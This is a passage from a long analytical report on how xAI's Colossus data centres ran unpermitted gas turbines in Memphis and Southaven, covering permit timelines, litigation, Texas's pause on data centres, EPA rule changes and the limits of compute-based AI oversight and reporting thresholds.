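The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's air regulator, told Floodlight that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules. Kathryn Guerra, a former TCEQ employee now at the campaign group Public Citizen, doubts that it can enforce them. She said the agency had resolved 39 of more than 1,400 outstanding enforcement cases in the past year. TCEQ replied that it had carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that the small number of enforcement actions reflected high compliance.

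People living near the Abilene site had much the same experience as those in Memphis. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the turbines, said she learned of the project only after construction had begun. The legal position differs because Crusoe's turbines have emission limits, which xAI's temporary ones did not.

### Do permits cost developers years?

Developers have a strong case that the grid is slow. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), large customers in Texas had asked for 474 gigawatts by August 2026, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 percent of the requests came from data centres. Many of those projects may never be built, but the grid operator still has to study them. Jim McMahon, of the consultancy Charles River Associates, told Power Magazine that on-site power was "faster, more self-contained"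 and increasingly separate from grid planning.

The evidence that air permits take years is weaker. SCHD approved 15 turbines with SCR at Colossus 1 in about six months, and Mississippi approved 41 turbines in Southaven in less than seven. Ohio's siting board took two to five months to review Meta's first plant. All three reviews covered permanent equipment, and the Memphis and Southaven permits set strict emission limits.

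Building the plants takes longer. Crusoe needed 13 months for its first 360 megawatts. Meta's first plant was due to take at least a year from approval, and xAI's permanent plant in Southaven won't be complete until early 2027, about a year after it received its permit.

A six-month delay is still expensive if everything else is ready. At $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for that long would lose nearly $900 million in revenue. A developer can reduce the loss, though not remove the delay completely, by applying as soon as it chooses a site, since it has to design the data centre and order equipment while it waits anyway.

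Meta's first plant was scheduled to take 15 to 21 months from application to service. In Southaven, xAI had 18 temporary turbines powering Colossus 2 just over three months after it first wrote to MDEQ. Skipping the permit explains only part of xAI's speed advantage. Much of the rest came from using trailer-mounted turbines, which xAI could also have done with a permit.

### What can a developer build before it has a permit?

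In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for large data centres and told the EPA to revise rules that affect them, including those under the Clean Air Act. The rule against starting construction early has been one of the EPA's main targets.

In September 2025 the EPA told Maricopa County, Arizona, that a company could put up the shell of a building before it had an air permit. The company still needed the permit before installing the polluting equipment, its foundations or its pollution controls. The Texas law firm Jackson Walker estimates in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* that the change could save months on a long project.

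A rule the EPA proposed in May 2026 would go further. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Rule to Redefine "Begin Actual Construction"* (2026) explains that only work on the parts of a plant that emit pollution would count as starting construction. Developers could clear and excavate land, put up building shells and lay some foundations and pipes "at their own risk", since the regulator could still refuse the permit or require a different design.

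Under this proposal, xAI could probably have laid utility lines and poured some of the concrete in Southaven without a permit, but it would still have needed one to install and run the turbines.

The EPA (2026) argued when it announced the proposal that the existing rule had delayed work with "no impact to human health or the environment". Opponents are more worried about the permit decision that comes afterwards. Keri Powell of the Southern Environmental Law Center told Truthout (*Trump’s EPA Wants to Fast-Track Construction of Gas Plants, Data Centers*) that a gas plant could be nearly complete before the regulator decided on it, which would put great political pressure on the agency. Environmental groups led by the Natural Resources Defense Council filed joint comments on the proposal in June.

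Southaven gives some support to Powell's argument, since xAI's construction schedule affected the timing of MDEQ's review. But the pressure there came from a data centre that was already running, and under the proposal it could not have run without another source of power.

The EPA had planned to finish the rule by September 2026, but it was still a proposal on 12 October, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026). The article also reports that the EPA may propose treating some temporary gas turbines as mobile equipment. This change could give future developers the exemption that xAI claimed, which the EPA did not grant in January.

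### Will the public still have a say?

In July 2026, the EPA also proposed letting states decide whether to announce minor air permits and take public comments on them for 30 days. Federal rules now generally require both as a minimum, although Texas already grants many small permits without a separate notice for each.

SCHD's permit for Colossus 1 was a minor permit, and it drew more than 2,000 comments from residents. If the proposal became final and the local rules changed to match, SCHD could approve a similar plant without asking residents for comment.

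In Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026), Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center said that many "minor" sources are large facilities that have accepted limits to avoid a stricter review. The EPA replied that the proposal would leave emission standards unchanged and wouldn't force any state to drop public comment. These statements can both be true, because the proposal changes who hears about a project and when. *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA had received more than 4,200 comments by the August deadline and had not finished the rule by 6 October.

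Several smaller federal changes also affect data centres or their power plants:

- From 26 October 2026, opponents can no longer use a plant's federal operating permit, which collects all its air requirements in one document, to reopen most decisions in its construction permit. They still can if the plant never had a construction permit, or if the public had no chance to comment or go to court. Plants built under Texas's quickest permits may therefore remain open to challenge.
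- The EPA said in July 2026 that its Acid Rain Program doesn't cover power plants with no connection to the public grid, according to Jones (2026), in *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*.
- Guidance from the same month concerns areas that officially fail an air standard. Regulators there can issue a permit before the developer has secured offsets, as long as the plant doesn't run until it has them.
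- On 2 December the EPA finished a rule on how states review the effects of federally approved projects on water. Owens (2026), in *EPA Narrows States' And Tribes' Water Permit Power*, reports that it reduces the power of states and tribes to block projects, including data centres. The EPA (2026) says it returns the reviews to their proper purpose of protecting water quality.

Congress is considering a broader change, a bill that would shorten environmental reviews and limit lawsuits against permits. The Senate voted 73–25 to advance it in November 2026, according to The Ritz Herald's *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Most Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rules*. More than 300 solar and storage companies support the bill because it would help their projects too, while environmental groups say it would weaken important laws and speed up gas plants. The shorter timelines apply to reviews under three environmental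 laws other than the Clean Air Act, so they would not directly speed up permits under that act.

None of these measures removes the penalties for building a major source without a permit. In 2026 a federal court in Michigan imposed a $100 million civil penalty on the operators of a coke plant for breaking the construction permit rules. It held several affiliated companies liable along with the plant's owner because they had so much control over it. The penalty is almost twice the maximum xAI would face if Judge Brown counted one violation a day up to her October ruling.

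### Why did Texas pause new data centres?

Governor Greg Abbott had once called the data centre industry a "gold rush" for Texas. On 3 August 2026, as opposition grew in both parties, he told the state's utility regulator and its grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving grid connections for data centres until they had audited the projects. Ten days earlier, most large customers had faced a deadline to put up $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, to enter ERCOT's next round of grid studies, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ERCOT postponed the round.

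The audit asked developers about their owners, public subsidies, electricity and water use, on-site power plants, and plans to limit noise and traffic. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that ERCOT had already planned to examine some of the projects, but Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements. The number of projects later rose to 465.

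At first the pause applied only to grid connections. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that it might not cover data centres that relied entirely on their own power, or those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area. Mondaq's article advised developers in a hurry to consider starting without an ERCOT connection. The pause could therefore have encouraged more data centres to burn gas on site, even though it was meant to slow them.

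Abbott dealt with much of that problem on 21 September, when he told TCEQ to stop approving environmental permits for data centres too. But in October, Public Citizen and another group, FracTracker Alliance, noticed that some construction permits were still going through. TCEQ suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

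TCEQ resumed its reviews in November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities. Public Citizen objected that nobody had published the findings. ERCOT didn't expect to complete the audit until 10 December, so the pause on grid connections appears to have lasted into that month. For a few weeks, then, a developer could again get an air permit for a gas plant in Texas but not a new connection to the main grid.

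The pause may return in a stricter form. Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt data centre approvals until legislators pass new laws. She takes office in January. Lawmakers have already proposed ending tax breaks for data centres and publishing their agreements with cities.

ERCOT sent out more than 250 questions for the audit, and 95 percent of the projects replied, but it promised to keep individual answers confidential. It later asked developers for permission to publish their energy use, water use, noise levels and locations. By 3 December only six projects had said they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then offered to publish the county instead of the exact location. It plans to release the answers from consenting projects in January, and the state will not name the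 projects that refuse.

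## How far did oversight lag behind construction, and why?

The first turbines arrived in Southaven 455 days before a judge first ruled that they were not exempt from permits. xAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Slow procedures explain only part of this gap. The turbines ran because regulators in both states decided that they needed no permit. They kept running because the EPA didn't overrule the regulators and no judge ruled on the exemption until more than six months after the NAACP sued.

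The table counts from the first dated evidence of turbines at each site, which is 12 June 2024 in Memphis, from a satellite image, and 1 August 2025 in Southaven. Wittenberg also says the Memphis turbines were running from June, but Cleanview dates the first generators there to May, so the Memphis figures may be several weeks too low. Most of the other dates come from the NAACP's injunction brief and *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by SELC, which represents the NAACP.

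| Event | Memphis, days from 12 June 2024 | Southaven, days from 1 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator writes that temporary turbines need no permit | 385 | 3 days before |
| xAI applies for a permit for permanent turbines | 203 to 233 | 21 |
| NAACP gives notice that it will sue | 370 | 196 |
| Regulator issues the permit | 385 | 222 |
| Opponents appeal the permit | 399 | 251 |
| NAACP sues | No lawsuit | 256 |
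| Judge finds that the turbines are not mobile sources | No ruling | 455 |
| Board rejects the permit appeal | 551 | 466 |

On day 122 in Memphis, the cluster had been online for about six weeks and xAI had not yet applied for a permit. At the same point in Southaven, 18 turbines were powering Colossus 2, and the permit for a different set of turbines was 100 days away.

### Finding the turbines

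Residents of southwest Memphis noticed the turbines from the ground in 2024, but aerial surveys were needed to establish how many there were and how many were running. On 9 April 2025, day 301, the SELC photographed 35 turbines from the air, more than twice the number previously disclosed. A second flight, on 24 April, used a thermal camera and found that most of them were running.

In Southaven, the first public sign that turbines were running came in November 2025, when neighbours complained about the noise, according to SELC. That makes it possible to divide up the 455 days:

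- 92 to 121 days until the first complaints (the SELC gives only the month)
- 75 to 104 days from the complaints to the NAACP's notice
- 60 days from the notice to the lawsuit
- 199 days from the lawsuit to the ruling

The lack of public information therefore accounts for about a fifth to a quarter of the total. It delayed the opponents but not the officials, since MDEQ knew about the turbines before the first one arrived and SCHD confirmed in August 2024 that the Memphis turbines had no permit.

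### One legal step at a time

A lawsuit proceeds one step at a time. The plaintiffs give notice, wait, sue, and then wait again while the judge considers requests to dismiss the case. A builder can do many jobs at once, and xAI installed turbines, brought in computers and sought approval for its permanent plant over the same months.

xAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Between the NAACP's notice on 13 February 2026 and 15 June, also 122 days, the case got as far as the Justice Department's request to dismiss it, and the Southaven fleet grew from 27 turbines to at least 60. Judge Brown took another 126 days to decide the government's request. When she ruled on the exemption in October, the NAACP had been waiting 177 days for a decision on its request for an injunction. The government's request for permission to appeal, which Setty reported on 30 November, could add another step.

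The 60-day notice is meant to give a polluter time to comply before anyone goes to court, and it may have worked in Memphis. The NAACP sent xAI a notice about Colossus 1 on 17 June 2025, and SELC reports that the company then removed all the turbines that lacked permits. But the Greater Memphis Chamber had already announced in May that about half of the turbines would go because the new substation was connected, so xAI could by then do without many of them.

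When the notice about Southaven came, Colossus 2 still depended on the turbines there. Aerial photographs showed six more turbines, added between 3 March and 14 April. The plaintiffs and the kind of letter were the same as before, but the result was the opposite. xAI's need for the electricity probably explains the difference better than the strength of the legal threat does.

### Divided authority

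The state line meant that opponents had to start again with a different agency, state rules and appeal board, though it didn't slow either regulator. MZX Tech bought the Southaven property on 16 July 2025, the day the NAACP appealed against the Memphis permit. Even if that appeal had succeeded, Mississippi's regulator could still have made its own decision.

The division of authority between the states and the federal government mattered more. Even after its January 2026 rule, the EPA left the decision on the Southaven turbines to Mississippi, which kept them exempt. Yet the EPA says on its website, as Floodlight pointed out, that it "generally will take enforcement action" when a state fails to take "timely and appropriate action". Buckheit, the former EPA enforcement chief, told Floodlight that he would have expected at least a stop-work order after some months, and that the EPA could have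 referred the case to the Justice Department.

If the EPA had issued such an order in January, the question could have reached a decisive point about nine months before Brown's ruling, though xAI could still have challenged the order in court.

### The effect of MDEQ's letter

Greenberg Traurig distinguishes between a regulator that declines to punish a violation and one that decides no obligation exists. In the first case, everyone agrees on what the company should have done. In Southaven, MDEQ had told xAI it didn't need a permit, so opponents first had to persuade a court that one was required.

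The NAACP argues that a company claiming an exemption must prove it qualifies, which would formally put the burden on xAI. In practice, the plaintiffs had to obtain the state's letters, commission photographs, hire an engineer and a health expert, and wait for a judge. A permit would have come with public comment and a right of appeal, as the permits for the permanent turbines did. MDEQ's letter came with neither, and few people outside the agency and the company knew about it.

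The letter also applied to turbines that xAI had not yet brought in. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines So It Naturally Added More*, MDEQ also treated the 19 turbines reportedly added between March and May 2026 as temporary and mobile. Under a permit for 27 turbines, xAI would have needed new approval to add a 28th.

Greenberg Traurig advises companies to treat a state's approval as "important but not conclusive", especially where federal rules point the other way.

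### Late penalties and new dependants

No court had fined xAI over its turbines by the end of November 2026. The maximum penalty for one violation a day is less than 0.3 percent of the company's planned investment in Southaven. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 would bring in about $5.3 million a day. To match that revenue, a court would have to find 42 violations a day and impose the maximum penalty for each.

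Small penalties probably had little effect on xAI's decision to install the first turbines, because it had a letter from its regulator and no reason to expect a penalty. They may have mattered more in 2026, because xAI added 42 of the 69 turbines after the EPA had restated its position and the NAACP had given notice.

By then, others had an interest in keeping the plant open. The Justice Department accused the NAACP of trying "to shut off the power supply for artificial-intelligence innovation" that the military uses, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Governor Reeves warned of damage to the state's economy. In Memphis, the city council voted in August 2025 to give a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI to the communities closest to its sites. The money compensates residents for living near the data centres, but they would lose it if the data centres closed.

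Most of these interests arose too late to explain the original exemptions, but they help to explain why the turbines have stayed. Mississippi's order of July 2026 lets the last turbines run until 14 July 2027, day 712, and allows 13 to exceed the twelve-month limit because their replacements are late. The state could hardly have given that reason if the turbines had never supplied power.

### Was the problem a lack of will?

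MDEQ exempted the turbines four days after xAI wrote to it. In July 2026, it inspected xAI's unpermitted earthworks a day after learning of them. The agency could act quickly, so xAI's building speed alone does not explain why oversight lagged.

Faster permit reviews would not have closed the gap either. If Mississippi had approved the permanent plant in 60 days, by 21 October 2025, the temporary turbines would still have been on site for 81 days without a permit. If MDEQ had instead replied on 29 July that xAI needed a permit, the company would have had to wait or openly defy its regulator. The SELC objects that the permit for the 41 turbines came too soon, three weeks after the hearing, which the group calls "an absurdly short timeline".

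"Will" can suggest that officials knew the law and ignored it, and the evidence doesn't show that they did. MDEQ may have misread the federal rules in good faith in July 2025, and SCHD's lawyers said they had followed the EPA's advice. An honest mistake is harder to believe after January 2026, because the EPA had published its position and MDEQ still kept exempting new turbines.

The regulators' decisions therefore explain why the turbines started without permits. Speed mattered afterward, because the remedy for a regulator's legal error is a court challenge, and the court took far longer to examine the exemption than MDEQ had taken to grant it.

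The earthworks case also shows that violations can take time to resolve even when the regulator is willing to act. More than ten weeks after MDEQ issued its violation notices, xAI was still negotiating a single settlement with the agency to cover them, La Nación reported.

### How long do permits normally take?

The Clean Air Act gives a permitting authority one year from the date an application is complete to decide on a PSD permit. The EPA also set a goal of ten months for its regional offices and the agencies that issue permits on its behalf, according to *A Time For Different Thinking Related to PSD Permitting*, a commentary by the consultancy ALL4. Mississippi issues permits under its own approved plan, so the goal is only a point of comparison there. The state took 201 days on the Southaven permit, well under both the deadline and the goal. Only 56 of those days came after MZX Tech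 revised its application.

National data on permitting times are poor. E&E News' *Strong opinions, shaky data in arguments over permitting* examined an EPA database that many state agencies said contained less than a quarter of their permits. The database showed that 67 percent of applications were decided within 12 months and 60 percent within ten. Of 189 complete permits filed since 2012, almost 85 percent were decided within a year. Part of the improvement may come from a change in reporting, because from 2012 agencies gave the date an application was complete instead of the date they accepted it. The later starting date leaves out time an applicant spends supplying missing information.

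These figures are about a decade old, since the Obama administration used the 85 percent figure in its budget request for 2016. Some cases also took very long. The database's average for Nevada was 625 days, across 16 permits. EPA (2015) guidance on processing permits on time cites the Avenal gas plant in California, whose application the agency had reviewed for more than three years after declaring it complete. The developer sued the EPA over the delay.

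Industry lawyers give longer estimates because they include appeals. In Bloomberg Environment's *Faster Air Pollution Permits Prominent on EPA* (2018), Rich Alonso, a former EPA enforcement official, estimated the wait for a final EPA permit at two to three years. An EPA official acknowledged in the same article that the agency didn't track how long its permits took. The time from application to the end of the appeal was 445 days (nearly 15 months) in Southaven and about 11 months in Memphis. xAI held its permits while both appeals were pending.

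### What would waiting have cost xAI?

xAI could have asked for a permit before bringing in turbines, and the cost would have depended heavily on when it applied. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the Tulane Road data centre on 7 March 2025, more than five months before MZX Tech applied for its power plant. The table assumes that xAI would have installed its trailer-mounted turbines at the same pace after getting a permit, and that 110,000 GPUs would have stood idle in the meantime.

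| Application | Review | Permit | Delay to the turbines | Revenue lost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2025 | 201 days | 24 September 2025 | 54 days | $285 million |
| 7 March 2025 | One year | 7 March 2026 | 218 days | $1.15 billion |
| 22 August 2025 (actual date) | 201 days (actual length) | 11 March 2026 | 222 days | $1.17 billion |
| 22 August 2025 (actual date) | One year | 22 August 2026 | 386 days | $2.04 billion |

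If xAI had applied in March, the delay would have been three-quarters shorter under the review Mississippi actually carried out. To do that, xAI would have had to choose the power plant's site four months sooner than it did and have the design ready. The revenue figure is also a rough guide, because newer chips can rent for much more and xAI had no outside tenant at Colossus 2 in 2025.

A smaller first phase might have needed only a state construction permit. By January 2026, Southaven had 14 SMT-130s with SCR, rated at 231 megawatts together, close to the 239 megawatts that Epoch estimates the first cluster's computers needed before cooling. At the emission rate that SCHD allows in Memphis, those 14 turbines could emit about 81 tons of NOx a year, well below the 250-ton threshold for a PSD permit. But xAI was planning a much larger plant at the same address, so regulators might have had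 to treat both phases as one major source. The state permit wasn't obviously faster either, since SCHD took five to six months over its own.

For Colossus 1, the wait for a permit could have been short. Musk chose Memphis in March 2024, and the first 18 turbines were probably a minor source. If xAI had applied by the end of that month and SCHD had taken as long as it did in 2025, the permit would have come between 30 August and 29 September, around the time of the launch. xAI would then have had to install the turbines, which might have delayed the cluster by a month or two. Applying that early would have been hard for a company that had only just picked its building.

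### Proposed remedies

Much of the debate about reform concerns faster permits. Fraas, Neuner and Vail, who studied permit times for power plants and refineries between 2002 and 2014, warned that a difficult process can delay or cancel new capacity, including gas plants that would replace coal. In 2018 the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, aimed to halve the number of permit decisions that took more than six months. Both of xAI's permits took roughly six months, so meeting that target would have changed little in Memphis or Southaven.

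The EPA's 2026 proposal to let developers build the parts of a plant that don't pollute before they have a permit would save some time. Earthjustice's *Comments on EPA's Proposed Rule* objects that the proposal reverses more than four decades of practice without a reasoned justification and would speed up harmful projects. In Southaven, the proposal would have saved at most part of the 96 days between the first turbine's arrival and when all 18 were known to be supplying the data centre. It would also have let xAI spend more money on the site before the Permit Board voted.

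Pre-approved permits fit the problem better. Mississippi's rules already let the Permit Board issue a statewide permit for facilities that move from site to site. Such a permit could require SCR on every trailer-mounted turbine and limit the number at each address. At the Memphis emission rate, a site could run about 43 SMT-130s, or roughly 700 megawatts, and stay below 250 tons of NOx a year. A developer could then register and start within weeks, with controls in place. Neighbours would lose their say on the particular site, as neighbours in Texas have under that state's standard permits. Developers also have no reason to register if the regulator will exempt their turbines from permits and controls.

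That weakness also affects stop orders. Shelby County's code already allowed SCHD to order a halt if a violation went uncorrected, but SCHD didn't think there was a violation. An automatic order would have to depend on a fact that leaves officials no room for interpretation, such as a turbine above the federal size threshold running without a permit number. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, when a hospital or a town may need a turbine the same day. The developer, rather than the neighbours, would then have to go to court over whether the turbines could run.

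Disclosure before construction would cost less and leave the regulator's powers unchanged. If MDEQ had published its letter on 29 July 2025 and the NAACP had given notice that day, the group could have sued on 27 September, 199 days earlier than it did. If the case had then moved at the pace it did, Brown's ruling would have come in mid-April 2026, when the plant had 33 turbines by the NAACP's count and 37 by the state's, before the fleet grew to 69. The Clean Air Act also lets citizens sue a company that only "proposes to construct" a major source without a PSD permit, but they can do so only if they know about the proposal.

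## What does the case show about governing AI through its computers?

No approval in Memphis or Southaven depended on how many GPUs xAI installed or what it trained on them. Some AI policy researchers want governments to track both as part of compute governance, which means overseeing AI development through the computing power ("compute") it needs. Colossus is a partial test of that idea, because xAI built one of the world's largest clusters in a country with working regulators, courts and newspapers.

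### Why regulate computers?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at OpenAI, set out the argument in a long paper on computing power and AI policy. AI development needs data, algorithms and chips. Anyone who obtains data or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that can't do two users' work at once. The paper gives four reasons why a government could regulate chips more easily:

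- Large clusters need big buildings, a lot of electricity and heavy cooling equipment, so they are hard to hide.
- The owner of a chip can stop other people from using it.
- Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one is.
- Very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

By regulating the computers used for AI, a government could find out who is developing powerful systems, influence who gets chips, and enforce safety rules. The researchers want oversight to begin during training because a finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train. People can also copy or steal a finished model, so a regulator that waits for its release may be too late. The researchers warn that reporting rules could expose trade secrets and threaten privacy, and they would not regulate small-scale computing.

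### Which of the assumptions held?

Few organisations can spend as much as Colossus cost, so a government would have few builders to watch. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, Colossus 1 cost about $5.3 billion at its launch size, and Colossus 2 about $36 billion by June 2026. The expense didn't slow xAI down, and converting existing buildings may have saved money. SpaceX's draft prospectus gives a figure of $2.7 million per megawatt, less than a quarter of what Epoch assumes for construction.

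The assumption about suppliers also held. All the GPUs that xAI is known to have installed in Memphis are Nvidia designs. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data centre GPU design at over 90 percent. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. xAI could buy turbines from several makers, but it had no comparable alternative to Nvidia's chips. However, Nvidia was eager to sell, and US export controls did not cover a sale to a company in Tennessee.

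In Memphis, gas turbines let xAI start the cluster before TVA had approved the grid power, and the claimed exemption let it run the turbines before applying for an air permit. The case is hardest to reconcile with the paper's passing assumption that building a large data centre "involves a complex permitting and power allocation process", which would give officials early notice.

The exemption also kept information about the computers from the public, because there was no permit application for the first turbines at either Colossus site. Air permit applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Epoch AI relies on these files because most data centres need a permit for their backup diesel generators.

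### What could people see, and when?

| Evidence | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First work visible in satellite images | 24 April 2024 | 28 February 2025 |
| Public announcement | 5 June 2024 | 7 March 2025 |
| First public figure for grid power | 150 MW, by November 2024 | 1.1 GW, May 2025 |
| First computers running | By 2 September 2024 | October 2025, by Epoch's estimate |
| Application for an air permit | January 2025 | 22 August 2025, for the Southaven plant |
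| Thermal images of running turbines | April 2025 | January 2026 |

The satellite dates show when work first became visible, but someone still had to look at the right piece of land to see it. In both cases, the announcement came within six weeks of the first visible work and months before the computers were running. A federal official who read the Memphis news could have known about Colossus 1 almost three months before it launched.

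Local leaders who had signed nondisclosure agreements knew about the project before the public did, and Nvidia and the two server makers had to know about their orders before the first rack arrived. The public learned the number of chips mainly from Musk.

Company statements are an unreliable basis for oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that companies can choose whether to disclose their data centres' locations, and that public lists vary in accuracy. In July 2026, regulators' emails showed about twice as many temporary turbines in Southaven as xAI had acknowledged, Stanciuc reported. When TVA connected Colossus 2 to the grid, Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but TVA didn't confirm the figure, according to Skidmore.

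Outsiders could see the buildings but not the AI work inside them. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* (2025), think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. They suggest that infrared images could show whether a data centre is in use, because constantly running chips keep it at a steady temperature. Neither kind of image shows which model is being trained or how its developer tests it. Sastry and colleagues point out that the owner would have to monitor its computers and report on them to provide that information.

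It can even be hard to find out who is using a data centre. Epoch says rental agreements for particular sites are often secret. The public knows the terms of Anthropic's contract for the Colossus sites because SpaceX was selling shares and had to describe its business to investors.

### How do researchers estimate a site's capacity?

Epoch finds possible sites through news reports, permits, social media posts and satellite images. It then looks for rows of cooling fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and ordinary factories usually lack.

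Epoch usually estimates a site's size from its cooling equipment. Its researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. They estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, multiply by the number of units, and subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, they estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A calculation from the water flow listed in a permit gave about 212 megawatts.

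If Epoch knows the number of chips, it can calculate the power demand directly. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers draw up to 127.5 megawatts. Epoch adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, bringing the total to about 145 megawatts, close to the 139 megawatts it gives for Colossus 1 at launch.

Epoch's cooling estimates came to between 77 and 118 percent of the figures it could check them against, some of which were themselves estimates. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method also doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside.

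This is accurate enough to expose a large exaggeration, such as Musk's claim in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but it wouldn't reliably show whether a cluster was 10 percent above or below a legal limit.

Epoch can also study sites in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a report on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia and estimates that the site has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. But as of 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered only about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 78 percent.

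### Did the 2023 reporting rule cover Colossus?

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that would have subjected clusters like Colossus to federal reporting rules. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the requirement covered machines in a single data centre that were connected at over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

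By one common measure, Colossus 1 opened almost exactly at that threshold. The result depends on how the speed of an H100 is counted:

- Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less exact but faster, and an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.
- Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that have been set to zero. It doubles the speed on the data sheet, but developers rarely use it to train large models.

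Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits with sparsity, or about 990 trillion without sparsity. The table applies the different measures to Colossus 1, treating all its chips as H100s.

| Measure | 100,000 chips | 200,000 chips | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 0.99 × 10^20 | 1.98 × 10^20 | About 101,100 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1.98 × 10^20 | 3.96 × 10^20 | About 50,500 |
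| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^20 | 7.92 × 10^20 | About 25,300 |

By the 16-bit measure, the launch cluster was 1 percent below the threshold. Another Nvidia data sheet rounds the speed up to 2,000 trillion operations per second, which would put the cluster exactly at the threshold. After the expansion to 200,000 GPUs, the cluster exceeded the threshold on all three measures.

The order didn't say which numerical precision to use, as DataCenter Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report* pointed out at the time. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the chip's fastest format. Epoch also believes that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity, and by that measure Colossus 1 had nearly twice the computing power of the reporting threshold. xAI could still have argued for 16 bits, much as it relied on the undefined term "mobile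 sources" in Mississippi.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). It specified that companies should leave out sparsity, but not which precision they should use. It would also raise the connection speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and drop the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

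The proposal would have required companies to file quarterly reports that included their plans for the next six months. If it had been in force in the spring of 2024, xAI would probably have had to report the planned cluster by 15 April, because Musk settled on Memphis in March. That deadline fell nine days before the first visible work and 51 days before the public announcement. A reporting duty based on plans could therefore have worked even at xAI's speed.

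The department published its proposed reporting rule on 11 September 2024, nine days after Musk announced that the cluster was online. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished that November. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

The government may have known more than the public. In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. The department keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI received the survey or mentioned Memphis. Confidential reports would not have helped the neighbours. The proposal also did not require companies to get permission before building, so an early report would have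 given officials information but no power to stop the project.

### What do AI laws regulate now?

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York regulate companies based on the models they develop. None of them requires a company to register a data centre because of its computing power.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

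California's law, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which also applies to developers of the most powerful models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Laws about models, such as the EU's and California's, set thresholds for the total number of operations used in a training run, while the 2023 order's cluster threshold was based on how many operations a set of machines could perform per second. If all of Colossus 1's original 100,000 chips had trained one model at 40 percent of their maximum 8-bit speed (an assumed rate), they would have passed the EU's threshold in about 35 hours and California's in about 15 days. Colossus 2, at its June 2026 size, would pass the EU's in about three hours and California's in about 32 hours.

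A duty based on models also applies to the company that trains the model rather than the one that owns the computers. If Anthropic trains a model at Colossus 1, Anthropic is the developer, even though SpaceX owns the machines. That makes sense for safety testing, because Anthropic controls the training. But a company could build the world's largest cluster and rent it out without having any duties under these laws as its owner.

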